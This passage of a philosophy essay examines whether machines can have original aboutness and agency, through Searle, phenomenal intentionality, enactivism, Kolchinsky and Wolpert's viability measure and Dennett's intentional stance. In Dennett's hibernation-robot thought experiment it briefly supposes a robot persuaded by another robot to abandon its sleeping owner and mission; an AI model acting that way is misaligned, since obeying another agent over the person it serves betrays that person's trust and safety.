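2. Only conscious states and dispositions to have conscious states have an aspectual shape.
3. Therefore, every state that is about something is either conscious or a disposition to have a conscious state.

Searle calls this conclusion the connection principle. The first step is easy to accept, because the courier can think of the bridge by the mill without thinking of it as the one the council closed. Critics dispute the second step, Searle's claim that no unconscious facts about her brain, behaviour or surroundings could determine which way she is thinking of it. Which way she thinks of it can affect where she rides, and an unconscious state might have that effect too. Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already includes consciousness, and that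 the argument fails on a more neutral notion. Fodor and Ernest Lepore object to the idea of a potentially conscious state. They can find no reading of it on which the principle is both plausible and strong enough to exclude the unconscious states that cognitive scientists appeal to.

### Meaning in experience itself

Phenomenal intentionality theory is the more general view that experience is the source of aboutness. On the usual version, some aboutness consists in experience, and the rest derives from it at least partly. A stronger version holds that all aboutness consists in experience. The theory covers only states that actually exist, so its supporters can accept that aboutness without experience is possible, though an actual machine that had it would be a counterexample.

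Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend the view largely by asking readers to attend to their own experience. When you see a picture hanging crooked, the experience itself determines what would make it accurate. There must be a picture in front of you, and it must be crooked. They say the same of thoughts. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The sounds are the same, but hearing the sentence in one sense is a different experience from hearing it in the other.

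They then imagine a creature whose experience has always been exactly like yours, although it may be a brain in a vat. They argue that the two of you share a great deal of content, but not all of it, since you may be looking at one particular picture and the creature at another, or at none. This gives a plausible result for Swampman. He still can't think about Davidson's own friends, but when he reads the sign at the river, he can come to believe that the bridge ahead is closed.

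### What makes a thought about rabbits

The main argument for the theory draws on a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit parts", because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts attached to one another. Pointing doesn't settle which, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

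Inner states raise the same puzzle. Pitt traces it to what he calls causal superimposition, which he distinguishes from the disjunction problem. In the disjunction problem, the possible causes can occur separately, as when a bird meets a monarch without ever meeting a viceroy. A rabbit and its attached parts, however, always occur together. So do a closed bridge and its parts, which means no training could have rewarded the delivery robot for responding to the bridge and not to the parts. Saul Kripke's arithmetic version of the puzzle defines an operation, "quus", that gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both operations.

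Horgan and Tienson think we still know which thought we are having. Thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have "tail-subsets". If how a thought feels fixes its content, the content is determinate even where causal relations leave several possible contents open.

One reply is that the two thoughts feel different only because we put them into different words. Horgan and Tienson answer with the example of someone who reaches for a tool in a workshop, aware that it is in a certain cabinet, while talking about something else. She thinks of where the tool is without putting the thought into words. But introspection has not settled the matter, because other philosophers report different results. When Robert Wilson had the thought that George Bush was president, he noticed images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches. He had the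 same thought again after a short break and noticed nothing distinctive.

Even if the two thoughts feel different, the difference might not give them their contents. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, discusses David Papineau's view that sensory experiences do not have truth conditions simply because of their conscious features, although they happen to correlate with things in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room describes a case that challenges the link between feeling and content. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you answer "12", but your conscious experience was of understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience fixes content, you misunderstood the question but still answered it correctly. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who also thinks content drives behaviour, because the content that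 experience supplied would have had nothing to do with your answer.

The argument also leads to a form of dualism. It assumes that contents are determinate and that all the physical facts together fail to determine them. If experience does determine them, then the physical facts do not determine experience either. Fodor called a commitment to an essential link between aboutness and experience "intellectual suicide", and the lack of a good physical account of experience helps to explain why. A contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* suggests a less demanding approach, arguing that assumptions built into our visual system partly settle whether we see rabbits or rabbit parts. For example, an animal that tracks a rabbit as one thing when a bush hides half of it treats it differently from a collection of parts. This may narrow the possible contents, though a sceptic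 could redescribe that behaviour too. Causal accounts do not fully explain what makes contents determinate, but the argument does not establish that experience does so.

### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

The courier knows her own address all day but seldom thinks of it. Her visual system does a lot of processing that never becomes conscious. Both seem to involve states that are about things. She could turn upstream while thinking only about dinner, and it would be strange if her belief about the bridge were not about the bridge while it guided her.

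Searle treats an unconscious belief as a disposition to have a conscious thought with the same or a related content. He denies that unconscious visual processing is about anything, because it can't become conscious. Horgan and Tienson hold that an unconscious belief gets its content from its functional relations to conscious states, and that some unconscious processing also has content. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has the content an ideally rational interpreter would assign to it, and that this content derives from the interpreter's own conscious states. Mendelovici's view is the strictest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory. She denies that unconscious beliefs have any aboutness of their own, though she allows that some unconscious processing might involve experience of which we are unaware.

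Mendelovici's answer is consistent, but it implies that no content guides the courier when she turns off without thinking. Answers that allow unconscious beliefs to have content make it harder to exclude machines. If an ideal interpreter can give content to the courier's unconscious beliefs, it could presumably give content to the robot's state C too. Searle, like Horgan and Tienson, can still exclude the robot, because the courier's unconscious beliefs are connected to her own experience and C, as far as anyone knows, has no such connection.

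### Agency in the first person

Brizio and Tirassa (2016) apply a similar requirement directly to agency. In *Biological Agency*, they hold that we can understand agency only in the first person and that a subject's point of view has causal powers of its own. They observe that no agent would think of its own actions as "behaviours". They take an organism's environment to consist of what is relevant to it, such as food, mates and dangers. Radiation can kill an animal and still not exist from the animal's point of view. By this standard, the bystander at the river cannot tell whether either detour is an action, because that depends on how the situation appears to the one who turns.

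Brizio and Tirassa do not try to prove that aboutness needs consciousness. They say that no single argument would change a sceptic's mind, and they describe the kinds of control system that follow from the claim. They also confine their discussion to living things, so their work gives no independent reason to deny agency to a robot. The experience of acting is also not enough for action, since Horgan and Tienson's brain in a vat would feel as though it were turning the handlebars even though it has no hands.

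### What a machine would need

To show that an artificial system meets the requirement, someone would first have to show that it has experiences. Its behaviour could not settle this if zombies are possible, where a zombie is a creature that talks and acts exactly like a person but experiences nothing. Searle credits dogs with minds partly because their eyes, noses and skin resemble ours. A robot lacks that similarity, so he would want evidence that its hardware has the same relevant powers as a brain. There is no accepted account yet of how brains produce experience, so such evidence is hard to recognise. Critics of Searle add that if zombies behave exactly like people who really understand, natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. This doesn't prove that there is no difference between them, but it makes it hard to see what experience adds to the ability to use language.

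A system's reports about itself are weak evidence of whether it understands. The entry on the Chinese room recounts a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT answered that it understood English words but, when asked about Searle's argument, answered that the argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Developers could train a later model to give either answer consistently, but it would still have learned to talk about understanding from people's writing, whether or not it understood anything.

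A thought experiment from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn comes closer to a test. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input just as the neurons did. Pylyshyn, who defended the view that thinking is computation, used the case against Searle. He argued that on Searle's view you would go on speaking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it, which he found implausible. If it did happen, there would be no outward sign. If experience would survive the replacement, brain tissue is not essential to it, though the chips would still have to do everything the neurons did.

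Showing that a robot had experiences would not show that they had anything to do with its steering. It might feel something when its battery charged, while its route planning used states unconnected to that feeling. For Searle, C would have to be a disposition to have a conscious thought about the bridge. For Horgan and Tienson, it would need the right functional relations to such thoughts. David Pitt defended the strong version of the theory in 2024, on which even this would not be enough. The state that turned the wheels would have to be an experience that represented the bridge as closed, and the map in the robot's memory would not be about the town.

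## The case that aboutness needs a self-maintaining agent

The delivery robot loses nothing when a parcel arrives late, and a bad training score doesn't threaten its existence, whereas a rat that keeps failing to find food dies. Supporters of the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that goes back to *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, think this difference is the important one. They hold that a system has its own perspective only if it must act to keep existing, and that meaning begins with what is good or bad for the system.

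The idea owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) discusses his comparison of an animal with a target-seeking torpedo. Both sense where the target is and correct their course. But the torpedo exists whether or not it is running, while for an organism, "to be going is its very existence". An organism constantly rebuilds itself out of new material, and when this stops, it is no longer an organism. Jonas concluded that purposive action requires a centre of "concern" as well as sensing and moving, and that an organism's minimum concern is to carry on being. By this standard, the delivery robot has no such concern, because it is still the same robot when its battery runs flat, and a technician can switch it back on later.

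### From self-production to sense-making

In the 1970s Varela and his fellow Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana described the organisation of a living cell as autopoiesis, or self-production. Reactions inside the cell produce its membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting away, so the reactions can continue. Varela later extended the idea beyond chemistry. He called a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another in this way and together form a distinct unit. He thought the nervous and immune systems qualified. Later enactivists stress that the unit must also be precarious, meaning that it would fall apart if these processes stopped.

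Self-production supplies only a very crude standard of good and bad. By this standard, every event a cell survives is equally good for it, and a fatal event leaves no cell for it to be bad for. A slowly starving bacterium would be doing as well as one surrounded by sugar. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether it is drifting towards the limits of the conditions it can survive, and acts to turn back before it reaches them.

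A bacterium swims fairly straight while the concentration of sugar is rising and changes direction more often when it is falling, so on the whole it moves towards sugar. Sugar is food for the bacterium because of what its metabolism can do with it, not because of anything in the molecule's structure. Enactivists call this sense-making, the process by which a system responds to its surroundings in terms of its own needs. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, mention a patient who takes slowly increasing doses of a poisonous drug to treat a deadly illness. Eventually the patient's life depends on an amount that would poison most people, so the same chemical has a different meaning for the patient's body.

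Thompson arranged these ideas into a series of steps from life to mind, which Froese and Ziemke adapt:

1. Life consists of autonomy and adaptivity.
2. An autonomous system produces its own identity.
3. A system that also regulates itself adaptively has a world, in which things are good or bad for it.
4. To have such an identity and such a world is to make sense of things.
5. Sense-making is cognition.

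The last step is the boldest, since many people would not call a bacterium's swimming cognition. But the earlier steps already give the bacterium something the four-line robot lacked, which is a standard of error set by its own metabolism and not supplied by a programmer or trainer. Suppose a chemist adds a sweetener that triggers the bacterium's sugar receptors but provides no energy. The bacterium goes wrong by that standard when it swims towards the sweetener and starves. The standard depends on how the organism works now, so Swampman, who breathes and gets hungry, would have needs from his first minute, although he has no past.

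### Conditions for agency

In *Defining agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out three conditions for being an agent. The system must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, be the active source of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by its own norms.

Being the active source means modulating one's relation to the environment, not just affecting it. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, call this "interactional asymmetry" and give the example of an organism that looks for food when it is going to need energy. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is acting, but one carried there by a current is not, even though its situation changes as much.

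Froese and Ziemke show why the norms have to belong to the system. They imagine a robot that must keep moving around a table without falling off. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had proposed that such a robot counts as cognitive as long as it uses what it senses to stay within its limits. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary rule that the robot must also stay on one side of the table. Under the proposal, the robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot and the rule matters only to the experimenter who imposed it.

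They propose two design principles for anyone who wants to build an artificial agent:

- The system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description.
- It must be able to regulate its interaction with its surroundings actively in relation to a limit on its viability.

Engineers can meet the second principle on its own by building a robot that respects a limit they chose, and Froese and Ziemke think such robots are useful for studying adaptivity. But the limit gives the robot goals of its own only if the limit comes from an identity that the robot itself produces, which is much harder to arrange. An engineer who assembles a robot has already decided what it is. Evolving the design on a computer doesn't avoid this, because the engineer must still define the individuals that artificial evolution selects from. Froese and Ziemke conclude that engineers would have to design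 conditions in which an agent could form by itself.

Kiverstein and colleagues follow an easier route suggested by Di Paolo, replacing metabolism with habits. Someone who drinks coffee every morning strengthens the bodily and environmental processes that make the habit easy to repeat, and the habit fades if they stop. The habit is therefore self-sustaining and precarious, like a cell. A robot with such habits could evaluate situations by whether they helped keep its habits going. If the delivery robot had a habit of crossing the bridge by the mill, closing the bridge would be bad for that habit, whatever the company wanted.

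But it isn't clear that it would be bad for the robot. Kiverstein and colleagues give smoking as an example of a habit that sustains itself and may harm the organism. A rut in a dirt road also lasts because wheels keep following it, and nobody thinks it has goals. They can answer that a rut doesn't regulate anything, and that an agent's identity comes from a whole network of habits that support one another. This reply makes their proposal more plausible, but they still have to explain why the network's persistence should matter to anyone.

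To describe a self-maintaining agent mathematically, Kiverstein and colleagues use the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which models a system as acting to reduce the mismatch between the sensory states it expects and those it encounters. Because the principle is so general that it also applies to two pendulums swinging in step on a shared beam, the researchers distinguish systems that only fit this description from those that choose sequences of actions based on the mismatch they expect in future. Critics object that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical relation between system and environment, and so leaves out the asymmetry that agency needs. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too soon to give up, but they acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has built the formal models they have in mind.

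### Measuring meaning by viability

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, make the idea precise more directly. They start with statistical information, which one thing carries about another if knowing the state of the first reduces uncertainty about the second. Many such correlations are useless to the system that has them. To find the useful ones, Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine scrambling the correlations between a system and its surroundings and checking whether the system becomes worse at staying in existence. The meaningful part is the least information the system needs to stay in existence as well as it did before the scrambling.

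Swapping rocks between fields wouldn't make them crumble any faster over the next year, and moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean would barely change how long they lasted. But if birds that had hidden food in one forest were moved to another, they couldn't find the food, and more of them would die. The birds' memories therefore contain a lot of meaningful information, while the rocks and hurricanes have very little.

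A small case shows how the calculation works. An animal needs food, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right. It has time to try one side and dies if it chooses wrongly. Its sensor points to the correct side 90% of the time, and the animal goes where the sensor points. Without the sensor, there would be one bit of uncertainty about the food, as there is about a coin toss. The sensor removes about half of it:

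Information = 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

If we scramble the sensor so that it points left or right at random, the animal finds the food half the time, and its chance of survival falls from 0.9 to 0.5. All 0.53 bits about the food are meaningful. If the animal also registers perfectly whether a nearby pebble is black or white, which is equally likely and unrelated to the food, it has 1.53 bits of information about its surroundings. Scrambling the bit about the pebble doesn't change the animal's chance of survival, so only the 0.53 bits about the food are meaningful.

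In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation, food is in one of five places in a row. The agent has 2.32 bits of information, which specify the food's location exactly. But it starts in the middle and can eat food up to one place away, so it gains nothing by distinguishing the three central places, and only 1.37 of those bits are meaningful.

They mention survival probability as a possible measure of viability but use negative entropy instead. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a system's possible states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so one with very high entropy is unlikely to be alive. But low entropy doesn't mean that survival is likely. If the animal had only two possible states, alive and dead, its entropy would be 0.47 bits whether its chance of survival was 90% or 10%, because the outcome is equally predictable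 in both cases. Negative entropy tracks survival more closely when there are many possible dead states. With one living state and about a million equally likely dead ones, scrambling the sensor would raise the animal's entropy from about 2.5 bits to 11.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy is necessary for survival but doesn't guarantee it. They prefer to use low entropy partly because it connects their measure to the physics of heat and work, and partly because it doesn't require a list of the states in which a system is alive, which would be extremely hard to make even for a bacterium.

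The measure allows for error, though not quite in the ordinary sense. According to Kolchinsky and Wolpert, a system misrepresents the world when its information makes it worse at surviving, as with a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away. The animal's sensor helps it overall, so it doesn't misrepresent by this definition, even though it is wrong one time in ten. Their formula for single occasions handles such errors better, because it gives a negative value, about −2.3 bits, when the sensor points left and the food is on the right. Even then, the content of the sensor's state is a set of probabilities, 90% for the left and 10% for the right, rather than the false belief that the food is on the left.

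### Regulation without life

Some accounts require a system to regulate itself but not to be alive or to produce itself. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) bases aboutness on feedback. When a variable strays from its proper range, the system corrects it, and its activity is about the disturbance that it counteracts. The paper sets six conditions:

1. Organisational autonomy. The system's own processes maintain its structure through disturbances.
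2. Feedback control. Error signals guide what it does.
3. Homeostatic variables. Success consists in keeping certain quantities stable.
4. Counterfactual sensitivity. It would respond suitably in other circumstances instead of repeating one fixed response.
5. Plasticity. Learning or adaptation can change how it regulates.
6. Requisite variety. It has enough internal variety to match the disturbances it has to deal with.

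A thermostat uses feedback to keep a temperature stable, but the paper excludes it because it lacks counterfactual sensitivity, plasticity and variety. A language model that only generates text also falls short, whereas an agent that learns from rewards in a changing environment comes closer. The variables that agent regulates can include "reward balances". But the company decides what earns the delivery robot a reward, so an enactivist will say the standard of success is still the company's.

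The paper is also inconsistent about how much it has established. It calls the result "quasi-intentionality", meaning that such systems act in a way that resembles aboutness, without claiming that their states are really about anything. Yet its conclusion refers to minimal forms of genuine intentionality. The six conditions support the weaker claim, because they explain how a signal can be useful for regulation but not how it comes to have content that could be true or false.

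Another idea is that autonomy consists in keeping reference stable. The delivery robot estimates distance travelled by counting its wheel turns. As its tyres wear down, each turn covers a shorter distance. If the robot detects this by checking its count against known landmarks and corrects for it, the count still stands for distance. A system that makes many such corrections depends less on people to keep conditions constant. The corrections also suggest what an error would be, namely a departure from whatever they keep the count in line with. Nobody has to have intended this, since evolved systems can make corrections too.

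This could be part of an explanation of grounding, but it doesn't settle what a state refers to. Suppose the robot corrects its count against satellite signals and someone sends it false ones. It will adjust the count to match them. We could say either that it has made a mistake about distance or that it was only ever tracking the signals, which is the disjunction problem again. The corrections also don't show that being right about distance matters to the robot.

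### Why metabolism?

An organism dies unless it feeds, but that doesn't obviously mean feeding matters to it. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, and goes out when the wax is gone, yet the wax presumably doesn't matter to the flame. Enactivists can reply that the flame doesn't regulate its relation to the wax. A guided torpedo does regulate its course, but its existence doesn't depend on doing so. Enactivists must therefore claim that precariousness and regulation together produce a concern that neither produces alone.

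Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that this claim doesn't follow by logical necessity and that it leaves unexplained why there is something it is like to be an organism. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is reasonable, but it means the argument gives someone with a different theory little reason to change their mind.

Hooijmans and Keijzer (2007), in *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition*, give another reason to start from biology, which is that organisms are the only naturally occurring embodied agents. A six-legged robot may look like an insect, but the likeness could be superficial, and researchers lack good criteria for deciding which features of organisms a machine would need. They call this the biological grounding problem. They think many cognitive scientists resist tying cognition to biology because of a tradition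 of studying symbols in isolation from their context, and they name this tradition after the logician Gottlob Frege. They may be right about why scientists resist, but if we don't know which features a machine would need, we can't assume that metabolism is one of them.

People also care about more than staying alive. The courier might skip lunch to finish her round, or risk drowning to save a child. An enactivist can answer that only a being with something at stake from the beginning could come to care about promises or children. This may be how human concerns arose, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't acquire concerns in another way. *The Problem of Meaning* already moves toward this possibility by allowing habits to supply norms. *What does it mean to be an agent?* uses Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure to rank systems as agents and explicitly separates survival from biology.

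### A robot with a battery to protect

Suppose the delivery robot monitors its battery and returns to its dock before the charge runs out. It stays away from a dangerous limit, much as Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires. Froese and Ziemke would reply that the engineers chose the limit. They make a similar point about a robot with inputs for "hunger" and "thirst". The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer takes them to be about hunger and thirst.

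Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure doesn't settle the matter, because its result depends on how viability is defined. If viability is the robot's chance of still being able to move at the end of the month, its information about the dock is highly meaningful, because scrambling it would leave the robot stranded. If viability is negative entropy, the result could be quite different. A stranded robot keeps its structure, as a rock does, and its motors and circuits may be in a more predictable state than those of a working robot. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, although they think it may in principle be possible to derive one from how the system and its environment behave. Until someone does, the measure can show how much the robot's information contributes to a given outcome, but not whether that outcome matters to the robot.

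The robot would be more like an organism if it kept everything it had learned in a memory that a power cut would erase, because recharging a flat battery wouldn't restore what was lost. But the robot still wouldn't produce its own battery, memory or wheels. A machine that had to find materials and use them to keep rebuilding itself would be a much stronger candidate. Froese and Ziemke leave open whether metabolism is the only way to exist by constant activity, so they don't have to exclude such a machine. *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* therefore goes too far when it says that enactivism denies intentionality to all artificial systems.

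Even this machine might not care about parcels. The closed bridge would be bad for it if it needed to cross the river to find spare parts. If it only needed to cross to make a delivery, the closure would matter to the company and not to the machine, unless deliveries helped keep it running.

### Thoughts with no bearing on survival

The courier's belief that the bridge is closed makes almost no difference to whether she survives. Other thoughts matter even less to survival, such as Kiverstein and Rietveld's examples of remembering a childhood home and thinking about all the objects that belong to the Pope. A person may remember the walls of the house as blue when they were green. If scrambling that memory has no effect on the person's survival, the viability measure counts it as meaningless, like the information about the pebble, even though the memory is about those walls and is wrong about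 their color.

*Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* also defines meaning by what maintains a system's existence, and concedes that this is not the usual notion. It defends the change by arguing that approaches based on propositions or knowledge have made little progress in explaining how meaning arises from physical processes. That is a good reason to study viability. But the change also suggests that the measure identifies which information is useful to a system, and that what the system's states are about is a further question.

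Kiverstein and Rietveld try to explain memory, planning and abstract thought without internal representations. They argue that these abilities developed gradually out of skilled interaction with things that are present. In planning, for example, a person coordinates her activities over a longer time with the possibilities for action that her surroundings offer, and shared practices shape those possibilities. The courier's afternoon already has a structure of streets, house numbers and people waiting for parcels, and she knows how to find her way through it. This account helps explain how a bridge can matter to her when her life doesn't depend on it. It is less convincing for her memory of the green walls, which would still be wrong even if she never visited the house again or did anything that depended on their colour.

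Froese and Ziemke would not accept this as a failure, because they explain aboutness by the significance things have for an organism, not by inner content that matches an independent world. But Dretske asked what makes a state true or false of a bridge, whereas enactivists explain what could make the bridge matter to someone. Original aboutness in Keshet's demanding sense seems to require both, since a state must represent something and also have meaning for the subject in that state.

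Sense-making is also not enough to count as acting on purpose. Froese and Ziemke say only that autonomy and adaptivity are necessary for intentional agency, and they expect to add further requirements. A bacterium might therefore make sense of sugar without intending to reach it. Froese has since argued that in enactivism, too, meaning has no effect on what an organism does.

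## The case that agency is a matter of the best explanation

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that once we know how well we can predict a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, there is no further question of whether it really has them. Dretske, Searle and the enactivists disagree about which fact makes a state really about something, but Dennett thought there was no such fact.

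### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we rely on what the thing is made of and the laws of nature, like a cook who knows what happens to a pot that stays on the burner too long. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as it should. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third is the intentional stance, which has four steps:

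1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its desires in the light of its beliefs.

The basic rule for the second step is to credit the system with believing the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. The courier can read, she has stopped in front of the sign, and her parcel is for someone across the river, so we credit her with the belief that the bridge is closed. We don't credit her with a belief about how many bolts hold the sign up, although she could have counted them. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually begins with true ones. If the workmen forgot to take the sign down, her false belief about the bridge comes from her true belief about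 what the sign says. We first attribute basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and then add desires for whatever the system believes will help it get them. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our expectations as necessary.

The predictions leave out a lot of detail. Suppose the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Nobody could predict the president's exact words, but we could easily predict that the president would dismiss him and that newspapers would write about it. We couldn't make those predictions with any usable extension of physics.

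Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". We could also "predict" that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

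### Why the patterns are real

This may seem to make belief depend on the observer. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. If we need the intentional stance only because we are worse at physics, our beliefs seem to exist only for observers with our limitations.

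Dennett replies that the Martians could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors and still not understand what had happened. To understand it, they would also have to see that he could have placed the order with countless other movements, and that the market would have responded in the same way. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

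In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) connects this to data compression. A pattern is real if it lets us describe some data more briefly than by listing every item. Listing the colours of 1,000 dots, each black or white, takes 1,000 bits. If the colours alternate, a short rule can replace the list. If ten dots break the rule, we can add their positions at about 10 bits each. The description is still little more than 100 bits long, so the pattern is real but imperfect. If half the dots break the rule at random, the rule and its corrections are no shorter than the list, and there is no pattern. Martínez and a colleague at the University of Barcelona have since derived a formal criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another.

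Similarly, "she wants to deliver the parcel and believes that the bridge is closed" covers many movements the courier makes and others she would have made if the road had been different. Some of her behaviour won't fit, because people forget things, get tired and deceive themselves. Sometimes two interpretations will fit equally well, and Dennett then denies that there is any further fact about what the person believes. He imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane. If they also call acetylene "glug", Dennett thinks there may be no fact about whether they have made a mistake or the word covers both gases, whereas Horgan and Tienson would expect the tribe's experience to settle it. Dennett expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice. He compares them to codes, where a longer message makes it less likely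 that two unrelated decodings will both make sense.

### A coin machine in Panama

In an essay he circulated in 1986, Dennett argued against original aboutness. A drinks machine in the United States contains a device that goes into a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs also put it into Q. We call this a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. The device then goes to Panama, where some quarter-balboas have the same size, weight and metal as US quarters. A drinks company there chooses the device because it accepts these coins. Although nothing inside the device has changed, Q now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and a US quarter now counts as a slug.

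Most philosophers would accept this, because they think the machine's states have only borrowed meaning. Dennett says the same about people. Suppose someone moves Jones to a planet where the animals that look exactly like horses belong to another species. When he sees one, does he believe that it is a horse, or does he now have a belief about the local animals? Believers in original aboutness think his state must have one content or the other, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there is no fact of the matter if the best interpretation doesn't settle it.

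Dennett also gives a biological example. Many animals, from fish to humans, have neural circuits that respond strongly to patterns with vertical symmetry. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, in nature, such a pattern is mainly another animal facing the viewer. In a fish, the circuit therefore seems to signal, roughly, that another animal is looking at it. But the signal could mean "predator", "predator, mate or rival", or just "symmetry". To decide, Dennett asks what the circuit is good for. If that leaves several answers, he thinks nothing else will settle which is right. This is the disjunction problem again, but he treats it as a fact about meaning rather than a gap in a theory.

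Dretske hoped that learning would supply the missing precision. Dennett objects, following Fodor, that there is no clear moment when learning ends and a state becomes capable of error. This objection is weak, because a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, as the one between night and day is. Dennett also argues that if a rat's learning can give a state its function, natural selection can do the same for states that an animal is born with. This argument is more convincing, but it extends Dretske's account toward Millikan's and doesn't show that either is wrong.

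Dennett's position on whether history matters is unsettled. In *True Believers*, a system's beliefs depend on how well we can predict it, which would give Swampman beliefs from his first minute. But Dennett says that if the coin device had reached Panama by accident, its response to its first coin there would have meant nothing. Later in the same essay, he says that what a thing can do is a better guide to its function than its history, which again supports attributing beliefs to Swampman.

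### The robot and its sleeping owner

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you plan to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need protection and a supply of energy. Someone might build a motorway through a fixed site, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot. While you sleep, the robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans. It may also meet similar robots that need the same supplies, and it will have to judge when to cooperate with them. Some of its projects could last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you and its mission.

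If an artefact can have only borrowed aboutness, this robot only seems to plan and decide, because its aims come from your wish to survive. Dennett argues that the same would then be true of us, because our aims are borrowed from natural selection. He relies on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Our brains evolved because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread. We can pursue other goals, for instance by deciding not to have children, but this doesn't set us apart from the robot, which can also turn against the purpose you built it for.

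An obvious difference is that you designed the robot on purpose and natural selection has no purposes. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he points out that it still favours features for some effects and not others. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He thinks meaning must start with a process like this, since otherwise every mind would have to borrow its meaning from an earlier one.

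This answer weakens his case against original aboutness. Natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so it could have produced the courier's belief, and the belief could still be about the bridge without anyone interpreting it. The argument works better as a defence of the robot, because it shows that a system can get its first aims from someone else's purposes and still come to have aims of its own. Searle could accept that much, since the Chinese room argument is about what a program lacks, not who wrote it.

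### Explanation as evidence

The philosopher Christian List adapts Dennett's method in *Can AI systems have free will?* by treating the success of intentional explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. In the same way, the fact that gravity explains so much is evidence that it exists.

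List defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to achieve or as rankings of such states. He thinks we have good reason to ascribe both to many AI systems, since a description of their algorithms alone wouldn't capture what they can do. A system can have such a description and still have beliefs and desires. People are biochemical systems, but political scientists still explain how they vote by what they believe and want.

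List considers two kinds of evidence especially relevant. The first is whether the system has stable inner states that play the role of beliefs. A language model that gives different answers when users rephrase a question may not have such states. But an accurate picture of the world could help a model predict text, even if its training rewards only prediction. Following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, he calls it "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have beliefs. The second is whether the system's actions vary systematically with its representations and goals. If they do, these states may explain its actions better than the details of its algorithm do.

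List leaves the question of which systems meet these standards to empirical research. He does not require consciousness, which he regards as a separate matter. He also does not exclude systems that act only when someone prompts them. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year.

List's version has a difficulty that Dennett's avoids. List says we have reason to treat a system as making choices if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining. If researchers found a short, purely mechanical account of a language model, the evidence for its agency would weaken, although the model would be the same. List can accept this, because evidence can change while the fact stays the same, but he then needs to say what the fact is. His definition of an intentional agent appeals to beliefs and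 desires, which brings back a question Dennett wanted to show we could stop asking, namely what makes a state a belief about a bridge.

### A table of conversations

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could match in everything they do and would do in other circumstances, yet only one might be intelligent.

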